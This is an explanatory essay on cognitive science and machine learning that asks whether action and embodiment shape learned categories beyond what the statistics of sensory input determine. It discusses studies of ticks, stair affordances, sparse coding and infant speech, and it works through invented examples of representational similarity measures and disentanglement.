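# Whether embodiment and action shape learned categories beyond the effect of sensory input

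## What it means for action to shape a category

Categorisation means treating things as the same kind even though the learner's senses can register differences between them. A child calls both a poodle and a greyhound "dog", a pigeon pecks the same key for several dark greys, and an image classifier gives one label to thousands of photographs that differ in almost every pixel. Psychologists and biologists have long disagreed about where such categories come from, and researchers who train neural networks now disagree about it too. On the behavioural-demand view, categories depend on what a creature's behaviour requires it to tell apart. On the sensory-statistics view, regularities in the sensory input and a general-purpose learning rule together determine the categories, which the creature then uses in its behaviour.

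If the behavioural-demand view is right, a creature with different limbs, different needs or no ability to move would divide the same sights and sounds into different categories. The sensory-statistics view instead implies that a learner could acquire the same categories from a good enough recording of those sights and sounds, whatever its body.

### Categories in behaviour and in internal states

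A learned category is a set of things that a learner has come to treat as alike, where "treat" can refer to what the learner does. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, defines categorisation that way, as any "systematic differential interaction" between an adaptive creature and its world. The word "adaptive" excludes cases like sand in the wind. Wind from different directions blows sand into different shapes, but sand has always responded this way and cannot respond wrongly. A pigeon that gets food for pecking one key when it sees a black circle and another when it sees a white one starts out pecking at random. Its sorting counts as learned because it makes fewer errors over time.

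Activity inside the learner also provides evidence. An experimenter can record how active each neuron in a brain, or each unit in a neural network, becomes in response to a stimulus, and write these levels as a list of numbers. Two stimuli that produce nearly the same list are similar for that system. When the system learns a category, the lists for members move closer together and the lists for non-members move away from them. Harnad illustrates this with a small network that he and Tijsseling trained on L-shaped figures in 1997. They first trained the network only to reproduce its input, and recorded the activity of its hidden units (the units between input and output) for each figure. They then trained it to sort the figures into three classes by the relative length of the two arms. Afterwards, the activity patterns for figures in the same class were closer together than before, and those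 for different classes were further apart.

Behaviour can change without any such internal shift. In another experiment Harnad reports, he and Pevtzow measured how well people could tell pairs of textures apart before and after learning to sort them. When the sorting task was hard, successful learners became worse at telling apart textures of the same class and somewhat better at telling apart textures of different classes, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. When the task was easy, neither change was reliable, even among people who had learned to sort correctly. Presumably the feature they needed already stood out, so they only had to attach a response to it.

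It is almost a truism that demands on behaviour produce new ways of behaving, but it is a substantive claim that they also change which things a learner finds similar. The texture results suggest that this claim is true for some tasks and false for others.

### The tick, the staircase and the chick

The best-known animal example of the behavioural-demand view is the tick that the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934). After mating, the eyeless female uses her skin's general sensitivity to light to find the tip of a twig, where she waits. She lets go when she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of mammals. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and burrows in; if she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. Experiments with artificial membranes showed that a tick will drink any fluid behind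 one, as long as the fluid is the right temperature.

Everything an animal perceives makes up its perceptual world, and everything it does makes up its effector world. Von Uexküll called the closed unit they form the animal's Umwelt. In his 1934 book, translated as *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he likens the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. To the tick, a deer, a dog and a hiker belong to one category, and a warm bag of liquid nearly does too.

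The natural history in the tick story needs some correction. *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2* (Long, Maskell and colleagues, 2023) lists carbon dioxide, odours, body heat, infrared radiation and vibration among the cues used by ticks that wait for a host and cling to it as it passes. Other ticks crawl after their hosts. Butyric acid does attract female ticks of the genus *Ixodes*, but it is one of many cues. When Long and colleagues cultured 31 microbes from around a deer's skin glands, ten made ticks linger and ten others repelled them, so ticks draw finer distinctions among smells than the old story allows. The story is still right that a tick responds to only a small part of its surroundings, and that this part suits a life of finding blood. But it gives no evidence of learning, since nobody in it observes a tick come to sort the world this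 way after sorting it differently.

James Gibson, an American psychologist, argued that an animal can directly perceive the fit between its body and its surroundings. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he used the word affordance for what the environment offers a particular animal for action. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to an infant. William Warren measured the affordances of stairs in 1984. Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) recount in *The affordance of barrier crossing in young children* that the highest step people judged climbable differed in centimetres between tall and short adults, but was 0.88 of leg length for both groups. The best step height was about a quarter of leg length, whether Warren measured the energy used in climbing or asked people which step they preferred by eye.

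For two people with legs of 80 and 95 centimetres, the ratio puts the highest climbable step at about 70 and 84 centimetres respectively. A 77-centimetre step is therefore an obstacle for the first person and climbable for the second, so the boundary between the two categories depends on the person's body.

Later work suggested that people's limits and movements depend on other physical abilities as well as leg length. Children of six to ten chose the same ratio of 0.88, according to Snapp-Childs and Bingham, but older adults set a lower limit, which researchers attributed to weaker legs and stiffer hips. Among infants, experience of moving predicted success at crossing barriers better than body measurements did. Snapp-Childs and Bingham had four-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults cross a gap, a foam obstacle and a single step, each scaled to 20–25% of the person's leg length. The four-year-olds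 lifted their toes proportionally higher than the adults did, which leg geometry alone would not predict. Across all participants, clearance grew by roughly two units for each unit of unsteadiness in the foot's path, so people seem to scale their actions to what they can reliably do.

Warren's staircase study is limited evidence that action shapes categories beyond the effect of sensory input, for two reasons. Warren asked people whether they could climb the steps, so the question itself called for a category defined by action. The same people could no doubt have sorted the steps by height if he had asked them to. Tall people also see a step from higher up than short people do, so the tall and short observers did not receive quite the same image.

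Harnad argues that all our categories are ways of behaving differently toward different kinds of things, and he counts describing them in words as behaviour, along with eating them or running away. His main argument is that the input usually doesn't determine which sorting is right. A learner can correctly sort newborn chicks by sex or by species, but it can't find out which the situation calls for just by looking at them. It also needs feedback on its mistakes. He adds a logical point from Watanabe, who showed that if every feature counts equally, a cygnet is exactly as similar to a duckling as two ducklings are to each other. The two ducklings share their colour, but one duckling and the cygnet may both be standing to the left of the other duckling, and such properties never run out, so something has to give some features more weight than others.

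The argument is good, but it supports less than the thesis. The chick-sorter needs feedback, which a teacher's labels can provide without the learner doing anything to a chick beyond guessing. Even guessing may be unnecessary. As Harnad himself relates, Biederman and Shiffrar worked out which visual features separate the sexes and showed them to novices, who were soon sorting at a level that normally takes months of practice, although expert chick-sexers insist on years of trial and error. Harnad answers that verbal instruction works only on a learner who already has categories for the words to name, and that these must at some point have come from sensing and acting. That may be so, but it is a claim about how the earliest categories are learned, and the chick example does not establish it. Also, if speech counts as behaviour, it is hard to think of a human category that could be evidence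 against the thesis.

### The case for the input

Defenders of the sensory-statistics view can answer Watanabe too. Features in the world occur in clusters. For example, feathers go with beaks and wings, and the surfaces of one object move together. A learner that tracks which features occur together can find these clusters without being told which groupings matter, and can give most weight to the features that best predict the others. Efficient coding, the theory that nervous systems strip the redundancy out of natural input, is the best-developed form of this idea. Even Harnad accepts much of it. He writes that in a world containing only boomerangs and shapes of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a learner would easily separate the two without feedback, and he doubts that anyone learned to tell figure from background by having errors corrected. On this view, action matters only because it changes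 what a creature sees. The view therefore makes the falsifiable prediction that two learners with the same input and the same learning rule will form the same categories, even if they need them for different purposes.

### Why comparing species does not help

A tick and a hiker plainly divide a meadow differently, but this doesn't prove that needs shape categories, because the two animals differ in much besides their needs. Ticks may fail to distinguish a deer from a dog by shape because they have no use for the distinction, or because they have no eyes. Ticks and people also differ in their limbs, brains, lifespans and where they spend their time, and any of these differences could be responsible. Agreement between species is no more informative. If a cat and a person both treat a cliff edge as a distinct category, the reason may be that depth affects their eyes in similar ways, or that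 a fall would hurt them both.

Evolution complicates the question further. Harnad regards natural selection as a slow form of corrective feedback, in which ancestors who could quickly tell certain colours apart left more offspring, and their descendants' colour receptors divide the spectrum accordingly. If he is right, past behavioural demands have already shaped the sensory input before an individual learns anything. A more tractable question is how action shapes categories within one lifetime, or during the training of one network, taking the sense organs as given.

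### Selection, signal and goal

Even within one life, "action shapes categories" can mean at least three things, and arguments about embodiment often run them together.

Action can shape a category by selecting the learner's sensory input (the selection route). An infant who picks up a cup and turns it sees many sides in quick succession, while an infant who lies and watches may see one side for a long time. If the two form different categories, they may still share the same learning rule and differ only in their input. Someone who thinks sensory statistics explain category learning can therefore accept the selection route.

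Action can also shape a category by providing a signal alongside the sensory input. When the image on the retina slides to the left, either the world or the eye has moved, and the image alone may not show which. A creature that has just sent a command to its eye muscles can use that command as evidence not contained in the sensory stream. A passive observer of the same stream would have to infer this information or do without it.

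Goals are another route by which action can shape categories, because only some distinctions affect whether a creature achieves its goal. Suppose a forager finds mushrooms that are red or brown, and edible or poisonous, and colour doesn't predict poison. Colour dominates what the forager sees, while poison may show only in a faint pattern on the stem. The statistics of the image therefore favour grouping the mushrooms by colour, but the consequences of eating them favour grouping by poison. The two views contradict each other only here, because the categories may differ even though the input is the same.

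The body can shape categories in any of these ways. For example, leg length affects goals by determining which steps are worth telling apart, but it also changes the height of the eyes and therefore what they see.

### Matching the input

To separate the effects of embodiment and action from those of sensory input, experimenters give two learners the same sensory data but let them differ in action, body or goal. This can be called a matched-input comparison. It is hard to arrange with animals, so researchers usually let one animal move while a second, passive animal undergoes the same changes of view, as in the experiment where one kitten walked and another rode along. The comparison is easy with neural networks because a researcher can record all the input one network receives while acting and replay it to another.

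The table shows which routes stay open in some typical designs.

| Comparison | Selection | Signal | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two species in their own habitats | differs | differs | differs |
| One learner moves; another gets its sensory recording, with the same training objective | same | differs | same |
| Two learners get the same recording, including the actions, with different objectives | same | same | differs |
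| Two passive learners, same objective, recordings from differently behaving agents | differs | same | same |

Only the two middle rows are matched-input comparisons. Matching the input removes any effect action has by selecting what the learner senses. If the learners in such a comparison turn out alike, the result shows only that action made no difference beyond the data it collected, not that action is unimportant. Replay has a related limitation, because a recording made by a skilled agent contains that agent's good choices of where to look, and the passive learner benefits from them.

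The effect of a goal can be hard to separate from the effect of the information that comes with it. A forager rewarded for eating good mushrooms receives information about poison that a network merely watching the same images does not. If the forager groups mushrooms by poison and the watcher does not, the cause may be the goal or the extra information. To separate the two, an experimenter can train the watcher to predict the reward as well. The same problem affects the network trained on L-shaped figures. Its internal distances changed when its task switched from reproducing the figures to sorting the same figures, but the sorting task also introduced labels. The network had no body and made no movements, so embodiment cannot explain the change, even if the goal does.

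### Training to predict and training to act

In the machine experiments, the two sides of the dispute usually take the form of two kinds of training. A passive predictive model learns to predict or reconstruct recorded data, and it does not act while it learns. It might fill in the hidden part of an image, or predict the next frame of a film or the next word of a text. Training adjusts the model's internal weights, written θ, to make a measure of error as small as possible, typically

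L(θ) = −E_data[ log p_θ(next | past) ].

Here p_θ(next | past) is the probability the model assigned to what came next, and E_data is the average over the recorded data. If the model assigned the right continuation a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69; at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. Every predictable detail the model fails to predict adds to the error, whether or not that detail matters to anyone.

An acting agent is a system whose outputs change what it senses next. Researchers usually train one by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when more reward follows them. The quantity to increase is

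J(θ) = E_θ[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step counts as 0.81.

Two of the routes, selection and the goal, appear in the notation. E_data is an average over a fixed collection, which the model cannot change during training. E_θ is an average over whatever happens to the agent when it acts according to its current weights, so changing the weights also changes the data, which is the selection route. The goal enters through the rewards, r. If two mushrooms lead to the same rewards whatever the agent does with them, the agent has no reason under J to tell them apart, however different they look. It has no reason to merge them either, so how far apart the agent represents them has to be measured.

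Many systems fall between these two. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action, so it has the signal route without necessarily having goals of its own. A behaviour cloning system learns to reproduce someone else's recorded actions. It produces actions but has no reward and no influence on its training data. A model trained by prediction can also go on to reinforcement learning, so "passive" and "acting" describe a stage of training and not necessarily the finished system.

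### Measuring whether two learners agree

Suppose a researcher has trained a predictor and a forager on the same mushrooms and wants to know whether they have the same categories. The researcher can show both networks the same stimuli, measure how dissimilar each network's responses are to every pair of stimuli, and check whether the two sets of dissimilarities agree. This avoids comparing the networks unit by unit, which wouldn't work because they may differ in size and a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. The same method can compare a network with a brain, where the same problem arises.

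Four mushrooms give six pairs. The numbers below are invented, and 0 would mean identical responses to both mushrooms in a pair. Predictors A and B learned to predict images, and the forager learned from reward.

| Pair | Predictor A | Predictor B | Forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red edible, red poisonous | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Red edible, brown edible | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Red edible, brown poisonous | 9 | 6 | 9 |
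| Red poisonous, brown edible | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Red poisonous, brown poisonous | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Brown edible, brown poisonous | 4 | 4 | 6 |

In both predictors the closest pairs share a colour. In the forager they share a fate.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the columns. A common version replaces each number by its rank within its column, from 1 for the most similar pair to 6 for the least, and takes the differences d between the ranks in two columns. For predictor A and the forager, the differences down the table are 3, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 1 if one ignores the signs, and their squares add up to 18. With n = 6 pairs, the rank correlation is

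1 − 6 × 18 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 108/210 ≈ 0.49,

on a scale where 1 means the same order throughout and 0 means no relation. Predictor A and the forager come out as moderately alike, mainly because both place mushrooms that differ in colour and in poison furthest apart.

Nearest-neighbour alignment counts the stimuli that have the same closest neighbour in both systems, and ignores distances to the other stimuli. In predictor A, the red edible mushroom is closest to the red poisonous one, but in the forager it is closest to the brown edible one. The other three mushrooms also have different closest neighbours in the two systems, so the score is 0 out of 4.

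For predictors A and B, the squared rank differences happen to add up to 18 again, so RSA gives the same 0.49. But all four nearest neighbours agree, so the alignment score is 1. By RSA, predictor A is as similar to the forager as it is to predictor B, but by nearest-neighbour alignment it matches predictor B completely and the forager not at all. The results differ because RSA uses the whole layout, including the distances between the large groups, while nearest-neighbour alignment uses only which item is closest to each one.

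A study's findings can therefore depend on which measure it uses. Work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that models of different kinds converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they improve, relies on nearest neighbours, while comparisons of networks with brains often use RSA. The size of the neighbourhood matters as well. If we count the two closest neighbours of each mushroom instead of one, predictor A agrees perfectly with the forager but only half the time with predictor B. Each mushroom has only three possible neighbours, so two pairs chosen at random would overlap by two thirds on average, and such a score means very little. Researchers avoid the problem by using hundreds or thousands of stimuli and keeping the neighbourhood a small fraction of the set.

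## What the statistics of sensory input can fix on their own

Harnad's main objection to the sensory-statistics view was that a learner can't tell from the input alone which way of sorting things a situation calls for. Defenders of the view can accept this and still hold that most of the learning happens before the learner needs to know this. Natural sights and sounds are highly structured, and a learner that uses this structure may learn to distinguish edges, objects and speech sounds before anyone rewards or corrects it.

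### Removing redundancy

The classic version of this idea comes from physiology. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what purpose is served by sensory relays, the points where nerve fibres pass their signals to other nerve cells. One of his answers, which fits the behavioural-demand view, was that relays might detect "passwords", classes of stimulus that call for a particular response. For example, a frog snaps at a small moving object but may dive under a stone if a large one appears overhead, and Barlow thought that certain cells in the frog's retina might detect things worth snapping at. He gave more space to the hypothesis that relays recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He did not think the two hypotheses were mutually exclusive.

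His smallest example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two others, X and Y, leaving it. In any short interval a fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't, so there are four possible inputs. Both A and B fire rarely, and B hardly ever fires without A. The relay assigns the most common input to the output with the fewest impulses, which is none, and the rarest input to the output with the most, which is an impulse in both X and Y. The percentages below are invented.

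| Input | Share of intervals | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A and B | 12% | 2 | Y | 1 |
| A alone | 7% | 1 | X | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses per interval drops from 0.32 to 0.21. No information disappears, since each output corresponds to exactly one input. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused:

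redundancy = 1 − H/C.

Here H = −Σ p log₂ p is the average information in a message, and C is the most the fibres could carry at their average rate of firing. The relay leaves H at 0.96 bits but lowers C from 1.27 bits to 0.97, so redundancy falls from 24% to 1%.

Fibre X fires when only one of A and B fires, so it signals a difference between them, which neither input fibre could do by itself. The relay produces this feature as a by-product, using only the frequencies of its input patterns. Barlow expected a series of such relays to end in cells that respond to quite complex features of the world.

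He also expected the recoding to make later learning from reward easier. An animal with millions of sensory fibres can't test every possible pattern of activity as a clue to food. But if a rat's code already ranks patterns by how often they occur, and the rat runs a maze once a day, it can look for clues to the correct turn among patterns that also occur about once a day. Reward would then select among candidates that the input had already supplied.

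### Edge detectors from photographs

Barlow's example had four possible inputs, but a small photograph has more than anyone could list. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, replaced the list with a quantity that a computer could reduce step by step. Their program describes a patch of an image, I, as a sum of elements φᵢ, each of which is itself a small picture, multiplied by coefficients aᵢ that say how much of each element the patch contains. The coefficients change from patch to patch, while the elements change slowly over the whole of training. The program adjusts both to reduce

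E = Σ [I − Σ aᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its description, summed over pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, with σ as a scaling constant. One of the penalty functions they tried was S(x) = log(1 + x²), which rises steeply at first and then flattens. With σ at 1, a single coefficient of 3 gives a penalty of log 10, or 2.30. Two coefficients of 2.12 have the same total energy (the squares add up to 9 in both cases) but give a penalty of 3.41. The penalty therefore favours sparse descriptions, in which a few elements have large coefficients and the rest stay near zero.

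Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest and used them to train 192 elements that began as random noise. After about 400,000 patches, most of the elements had become short bars and edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to much the same patterns.

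The program learns edges because of how brightness varies in photographs of natural scenes. Where a tree trunk stands against the sky, brightness changes sharply along a whole line of pixels. Describing that line with single pixels takes dozens of active coefficients, but describing it with an edge at the right place and angle takes about one. If an element happens to look slightly like a vertical edge, the program uses it to describe vertical edges. Each use shifts the element towards the part of the patch that the description missed, which strengthens the resemblance.

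Two further results show that the outcome depends on the input. When Olshausen and Field trained the same program on artificial images composed of a few gratings, it learned gratings, and when they used scattered bright pixels, it learned single pixels. They also applied principal components analysis, an older method that uses only how pairs of pixels vary together. It produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly resembled no known cell. The patterns looked the same when the input was noise with the photographs' mix of coarse and fine detail but no edges. This is because edges depend on relations among many pixels, which the sparseness penalty can use but pairwise correlations don't capture.

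This is strong evidence that a learner needs neither a goal nor a body to acquire edge detectors. It doesn't show that the brain acquires them that way, since evolution could have built some of them in. Edges are also much simpler than categories such as dogs and cups. Olshausen and Field left open how to explain cells that prefer one direction of movement and cells at later stages of vision.

### Grouping the views of one object

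The front and back of a cup may share hardly any edges, so a sparse description of single images would not group them. A learner can group them by using the order of images in time as a substitute for labels, because a cup seen now will probably still be in view a moment later, slightly turned.

One way to learn categories from sensory input alone is to predict the next input. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences. Its internal states for nouns grouped together, separate from those for verbs, although the words had no part-of-speech labels. Nouns can precede and follow the same sorts of words, so representing them alike improves prediction. Similarly, a network that predicts the next frame of a film benefits from representing two views of a cup alike if similar frames follow them.

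Predicting a frame pixel by pixel spends much of the learner's capacity on leaves and flickering light. Contrastive learning sets an easier problem, in which the network only has to tell the true successor of a frame from false ones taken from elsewhere. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers and gives each candidate a score s, which is higher the more its list resembles that of the current frame. The error is

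L = −log [ exp(s_true) / Σ exp(s) ],

where the sum runs over the true successor and all the false ones. Suppose the true successor scores 2 and three false ones score 0. The network then gives the right answer a probability of 0.71, and the error is 0.34. If training raises the true score to 4, the probability is 0.95 and the error 0.05.

To reduce this error, the network has to move successive views closer together and views of other things further away. The front of the cup never directly precedes the back, but each view resembles the next, from front to three-quarter to side and so on round, so the whole series tends to end up in one region. The network can drop details that don't help to pick out the next view, such as a passing shadow. Slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski published in 2002, uses the same regularity and extracts the quantities that change most slowly in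 a fast-changing input. Their network largely learned to recognise objects despite changes in position, size and rotation.

The method groups whatever regularly occurs together, which isn't always a single object. If a cup never leaves its saucer in the film, the method has no basis for separating the two. Still photographs have no next frame, so researchers have to make substitutes, typically by cropping and recolouring each picture. Recolouring trains the network to ignore colour, so a network trained this way on mushrooms might group red ones with brown ones.

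### How often infants hear each sound

Infants face a similar problem with speech. The sounds [d] and [t] vary with every speaker and sentence, and languages differ in which variations matter. By the end of their first year, infants have stopped hearing many distinctions that their own language doesn't use. Learning which sounds distinguish words, as in "bear" and "pear", happens too late to explain this. In the experiments available by 2002, infants didn't reliably tell such pairs of meaningful words apart before about 17 months. Maye, Werker and Gerken (2002) proposed a different cue in *Infant sensitivity to distributional information can affect phonetic discrimination*.

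The sounds people produce cluster around two values if their language distinguishes two sounds, and around one if it doesn't. Maye and colleagues made a series of eight syllables that ran in small steps from [da] to [ta], with the [t] of "stop", which English speakers find hard to distinguish from [d] at the start of a syllable. Twenty-four six-month-olds and 24 eight-month-olds listened for 2.3 minutes. All of them heard the whole series and some filler syllables, but half heard the syllables near the two ends most often, and half heard the middle ones most often.

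The test measured how long the infants looked at a checkerboard while a loudspeaker either repeated one syllable or alternated between the two ends of the series. Infants who can't hear the alternation should look equally long in both cases. Both groups had heard the test syllables equally often. After two-peaked input, six-month-olds looked for 6.4 seconds during repetition and 5.7 during alternation, and the figures for eight-month-olds were similar. After one-peaked input, the difference was negligible. Other infants of about this age could discriminate the contrast without training, so Maye and colleagues concluded that one-peaked input had made the infants worse at it.

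The experiment fits the sensory-statistics view very well, because the infants sat on a parent's lap, nothing depended on their response, and the syllables had no meanings. But the statistical support is weaker than readers might expect for such a famous experiment. The direct test for a difference between the two groups' reactions to alternation narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063), and the conclusion rests on finding a reliable effect in one group and none in the other. Age also matters, since Yoshida and colleagues reported in 2010 that ten-month-olds showed signs of learning from two-peaked input only after twice the exposure.

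Speech has two peaks because speakers keep [d] and [t] apart to distinguish words. The infant can pick up the categories passively, but they are in the input because of other people's behavioural demands.

### Categories from what stays the same

A more general account of how infants get from raw sensation to concepts combines learning from frequencies with learning from sequences. It starts from invariants, James Gibson's term for whatever persists while other things change. When we turn our heads, the image on each retina changes but the layout of the room doesn't. A brain that extracts the layout has far fewer numbers to deal with, and has the beginnings of a representation of space.

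Objects have different invariants from places. The parts of a solid object keep their relative positions when it moves, and the colours on its surface keep their relations when the light changes. Actions have their own invariants too. The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to the joints of actors dressed in black and filmed them in a dark room. People who saw only the moving lights recognised walking, running or dancing within a fraction of a second, so the pattern of movement must carry enough information to identify these actions without a visible body. Because places, objects and actions have different invariants, an infant who picks up invariants could come to treat the three separately without having been born with the distinction.

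On this account, specific concepts then form where features cluster. That would explain why children learn nouns such as "dog" before adjectives such as "brown", even though "brown" refers to only one property. Dogs resemble each other in shape, sound and movement, whereas a brown shoe, a brown cow and a brown log have little in common besides their colour. A child can pick out brown things only after learning to attend to colour separately.

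Clusters are nested, however. The cluster of Scotch terriers lies inside the cluster of dogs, which lies inside the cluster of mammals, and nothing in the animals' appearance selects one of these levels. On this account, a child takes a word to refer to the smallest cluster that contains all the examples heard so far. A child who has heard "dog" used for a spaniel, a terrier and a German shepherd will take it to mean dogs. This works only because somebody else has already chosen the level and named it. Words are part of the input too, so the sensory-statistics view still holds, but the categories again depend partly on the needs of other speakers.

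### Comparing networks with the visual cortex

If the input largely determines the categories, learners of different designs should form similar representations when trained on similar images. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this with 224 existing vision networks. They measured how well each network's responses to photographs predicted activity in the higher visual cortex of people who had viewed the same photographs in a brain scanner. They then compared networks whose main difference was their architecture, training objective or training images.

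Architecture made little difference to how well the networks predicted brain responses. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, did about as well as transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other. Training objectives as different as contrastive learning on images and matching images to captions also gave nearly equal results. The largest and most consistent differences came from the training images.

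In a more controlled test, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*) trained one family of networks themselves and varied its size, the amount of training and the type of image. All three affected how closely the networks resembled the brain. The closest match came from the largest networks trained longest on the kinds of scene people see, rather than on satellite or microscope images.

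These results favour the sensory-statistics view, with two reservations. First, Conwell and colleagues point out that networks with clearly different internal representations often predicted the brain data equally well, so the usual methods may be too flexible to detect the differences. One of these methods gives each network's features new weights to fit the brain data, which lets two networks score alike even if they group images quite differently. Second, none of the networks had to act on its input, so the comparison can't show whether acting would have made more difference than replacing one passive objective with another.

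### A learning rule includes a choice of error

Every learning rule treats some mistakes as worse than others. In photographs of natural scenes, squared pixel error depends mostly on broad patches of light and dark, so Olshausen and Field filtered their photographs before training to give finer detail more weight. This was a reasonable choice, but the photographs didn't require it. Similarly, a researcher who recolours pictures for contrastive learning has decided that colour is irrelevant. An error measure can also be based on a particular task, in which case it directly reflects a goal.

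Barlow later came to see the choice of code as less automatic. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) still emphasises statistics but drops the claim that the brain uses them mainly for compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, whereas the primary visual cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, so the brain seems to add redundancy between the eye and the cortex. Compression would also make learning harder, because each neuron in a tightly packed code helps represent many different inputs. The brain then has no good way to count how often any one input has occurred, and it needs such counts to learn what predicts what.

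Barlow now argued that the best code depends on what the brain will use it for. Almost all animals share some of these uses, such as prediction and detecting faint signals, and a general-purpose rule could serve those. But he also wanted as few neurons as possible to respond to both of two inputs that the animal must tell apart, while he saw no harm in overlap between inputs that call for the same action. The brain needs some information about the actions to apply that rule.

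### Why input does not identify its own causes

Without further assumptions about the learner or the data, a network cannot be guaranteed to recover the factors that produced a set of unlabelled images, such as size, colour and position, each in its own part of the code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, after many researchers had hoped that unlabelled images would be enough.

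A simple case shows the reason. Suppose two factors determine how a mushroom looks, the width of its cap, z₁, and the darkness of its stem, z₂. Each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither predicts the other. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

On a chart with z₁ along one axis and z₂ along the other, z₁² + z₂² is the squared distance from the centre. The mushrooms therefore form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define

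u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. For these Gaussian factors, zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂, though each mixes cap width with stem darkness.

If a function g turns (z₁, z₂) into an image, then undoing the rotation and applying g turns (u₁, u₂) into the same image. Both descriptions give every possible image the same probability. So a learner could study mushrooms forever and model them perfectly without finding out whether they vary in width and darkness or in the two mixtures.

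The choice affects categories. Suppose one learner divides the mushrooms at z₁ = 0, into wide and narrow caps, and another at u₁ = 0. The two dividing lines cross at 45 degrees, so the learners classify mushrooms differently in two opposite 45-degree wedges. They therefore disagree about a quarter of all mushrooms, even though they have the same data and fit it equally well.

Unlike the round cloud, other clouds change when rotated. If each factor is usually near zero and occasionally large, the cloud is shaped like a cross with its arms along the true axes. This shape allowed Olshausen and Field's program to recover the gratings from which they had composed their artificial images. But the program also relied on the assumption that images are sums of elements. Without a restriction of that kind, one can stretch each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the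 stretching. This produces two new factors that are also independent and account for the images just as well, but each thoroughly mixes the original two. Locatello and colleagues use this construction in their proof.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 models trained on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no dependable way to pick out the good models without labels.

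The theorem still allows some uses of unlabelled input. If mushrooms fall into two well-separated clusters, a learner can find the clusters whatever axes it uses. The missing assumptions also need not come from action. A learner might assume that causes are sparse, or that they change slowly, and both assumptions suit many environments. Time order can help too, because the theorem concerns collections of separate images. If cap width changes slowly over a film and stem darkness changes fast, the mixtures u₁ and u₂ will each contain both slow and fast changes, and a learner that looks for the slowest-changing quantity will find cap width.

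## How a learner's movements choose what it senses

Olshausen and Field chose the photographs their program learned edges from, and the infants in the speech experiment heard whatever the loudspeaker played. A learner that can move has more influence over its data, so its movements can shape what it learns by changing what it senses (the selection route).

### Two foragers in one landscape

A policy, written π, is a learner's rule for choosing actions. The frequency with which a learner meets some kind of object x depends on the policy as well as on the environment:

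p_π(x) = Σ d_π(place) × p(x | place).

Here p(x | place) is the share of x among the objects at a place, which is a property of the environment. The other factor, d_π(place), is the share of looks that a learner with policy π directs at that place.

Suppose two foragers have the same eyes, but one spends most of its time in a wood and the other in a meadow. Pine cones make up 80% of the objects in the wood and 10% of those in the meadow, and the rest are mushrooms.

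| | Looks in the wood | Looks in the meadow | Cones among objects met | Mushrooms among objects met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager A | 90% | 10% | 73% | 27% |
| Forager B | 10% | 90% | 17% | 83% |

These frequencies can lead to different categories even if both foragers get no reward and learn only by predicting what they will see next. Suppose there are two equally common species of cone and two of mushroom, and a forager that can't tell two species apart has to guess between two equally likely next views. Each such guess adds log 2, or 0.69, to the prediction error. Forager A lowers its average error by 0.51 if it learns to tell the cones apart, but only by 0.19 if it learns to tell the mushrooms apart. For forager B the figures are 0.12 and 0.58. If each can learn only one of these distinctions, A will learn to tell the cones apart and B the mushrooms.

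A policy also sets the order and duration of views. A forager that walks around each mushroom gets a series of overlapping views, which it can join into one object if it groups successive images. A forager that passes just as many mushrooms but glances at each only once has no data from which to learn that the front and back belong together.

### What toddlers put in front of their eyes

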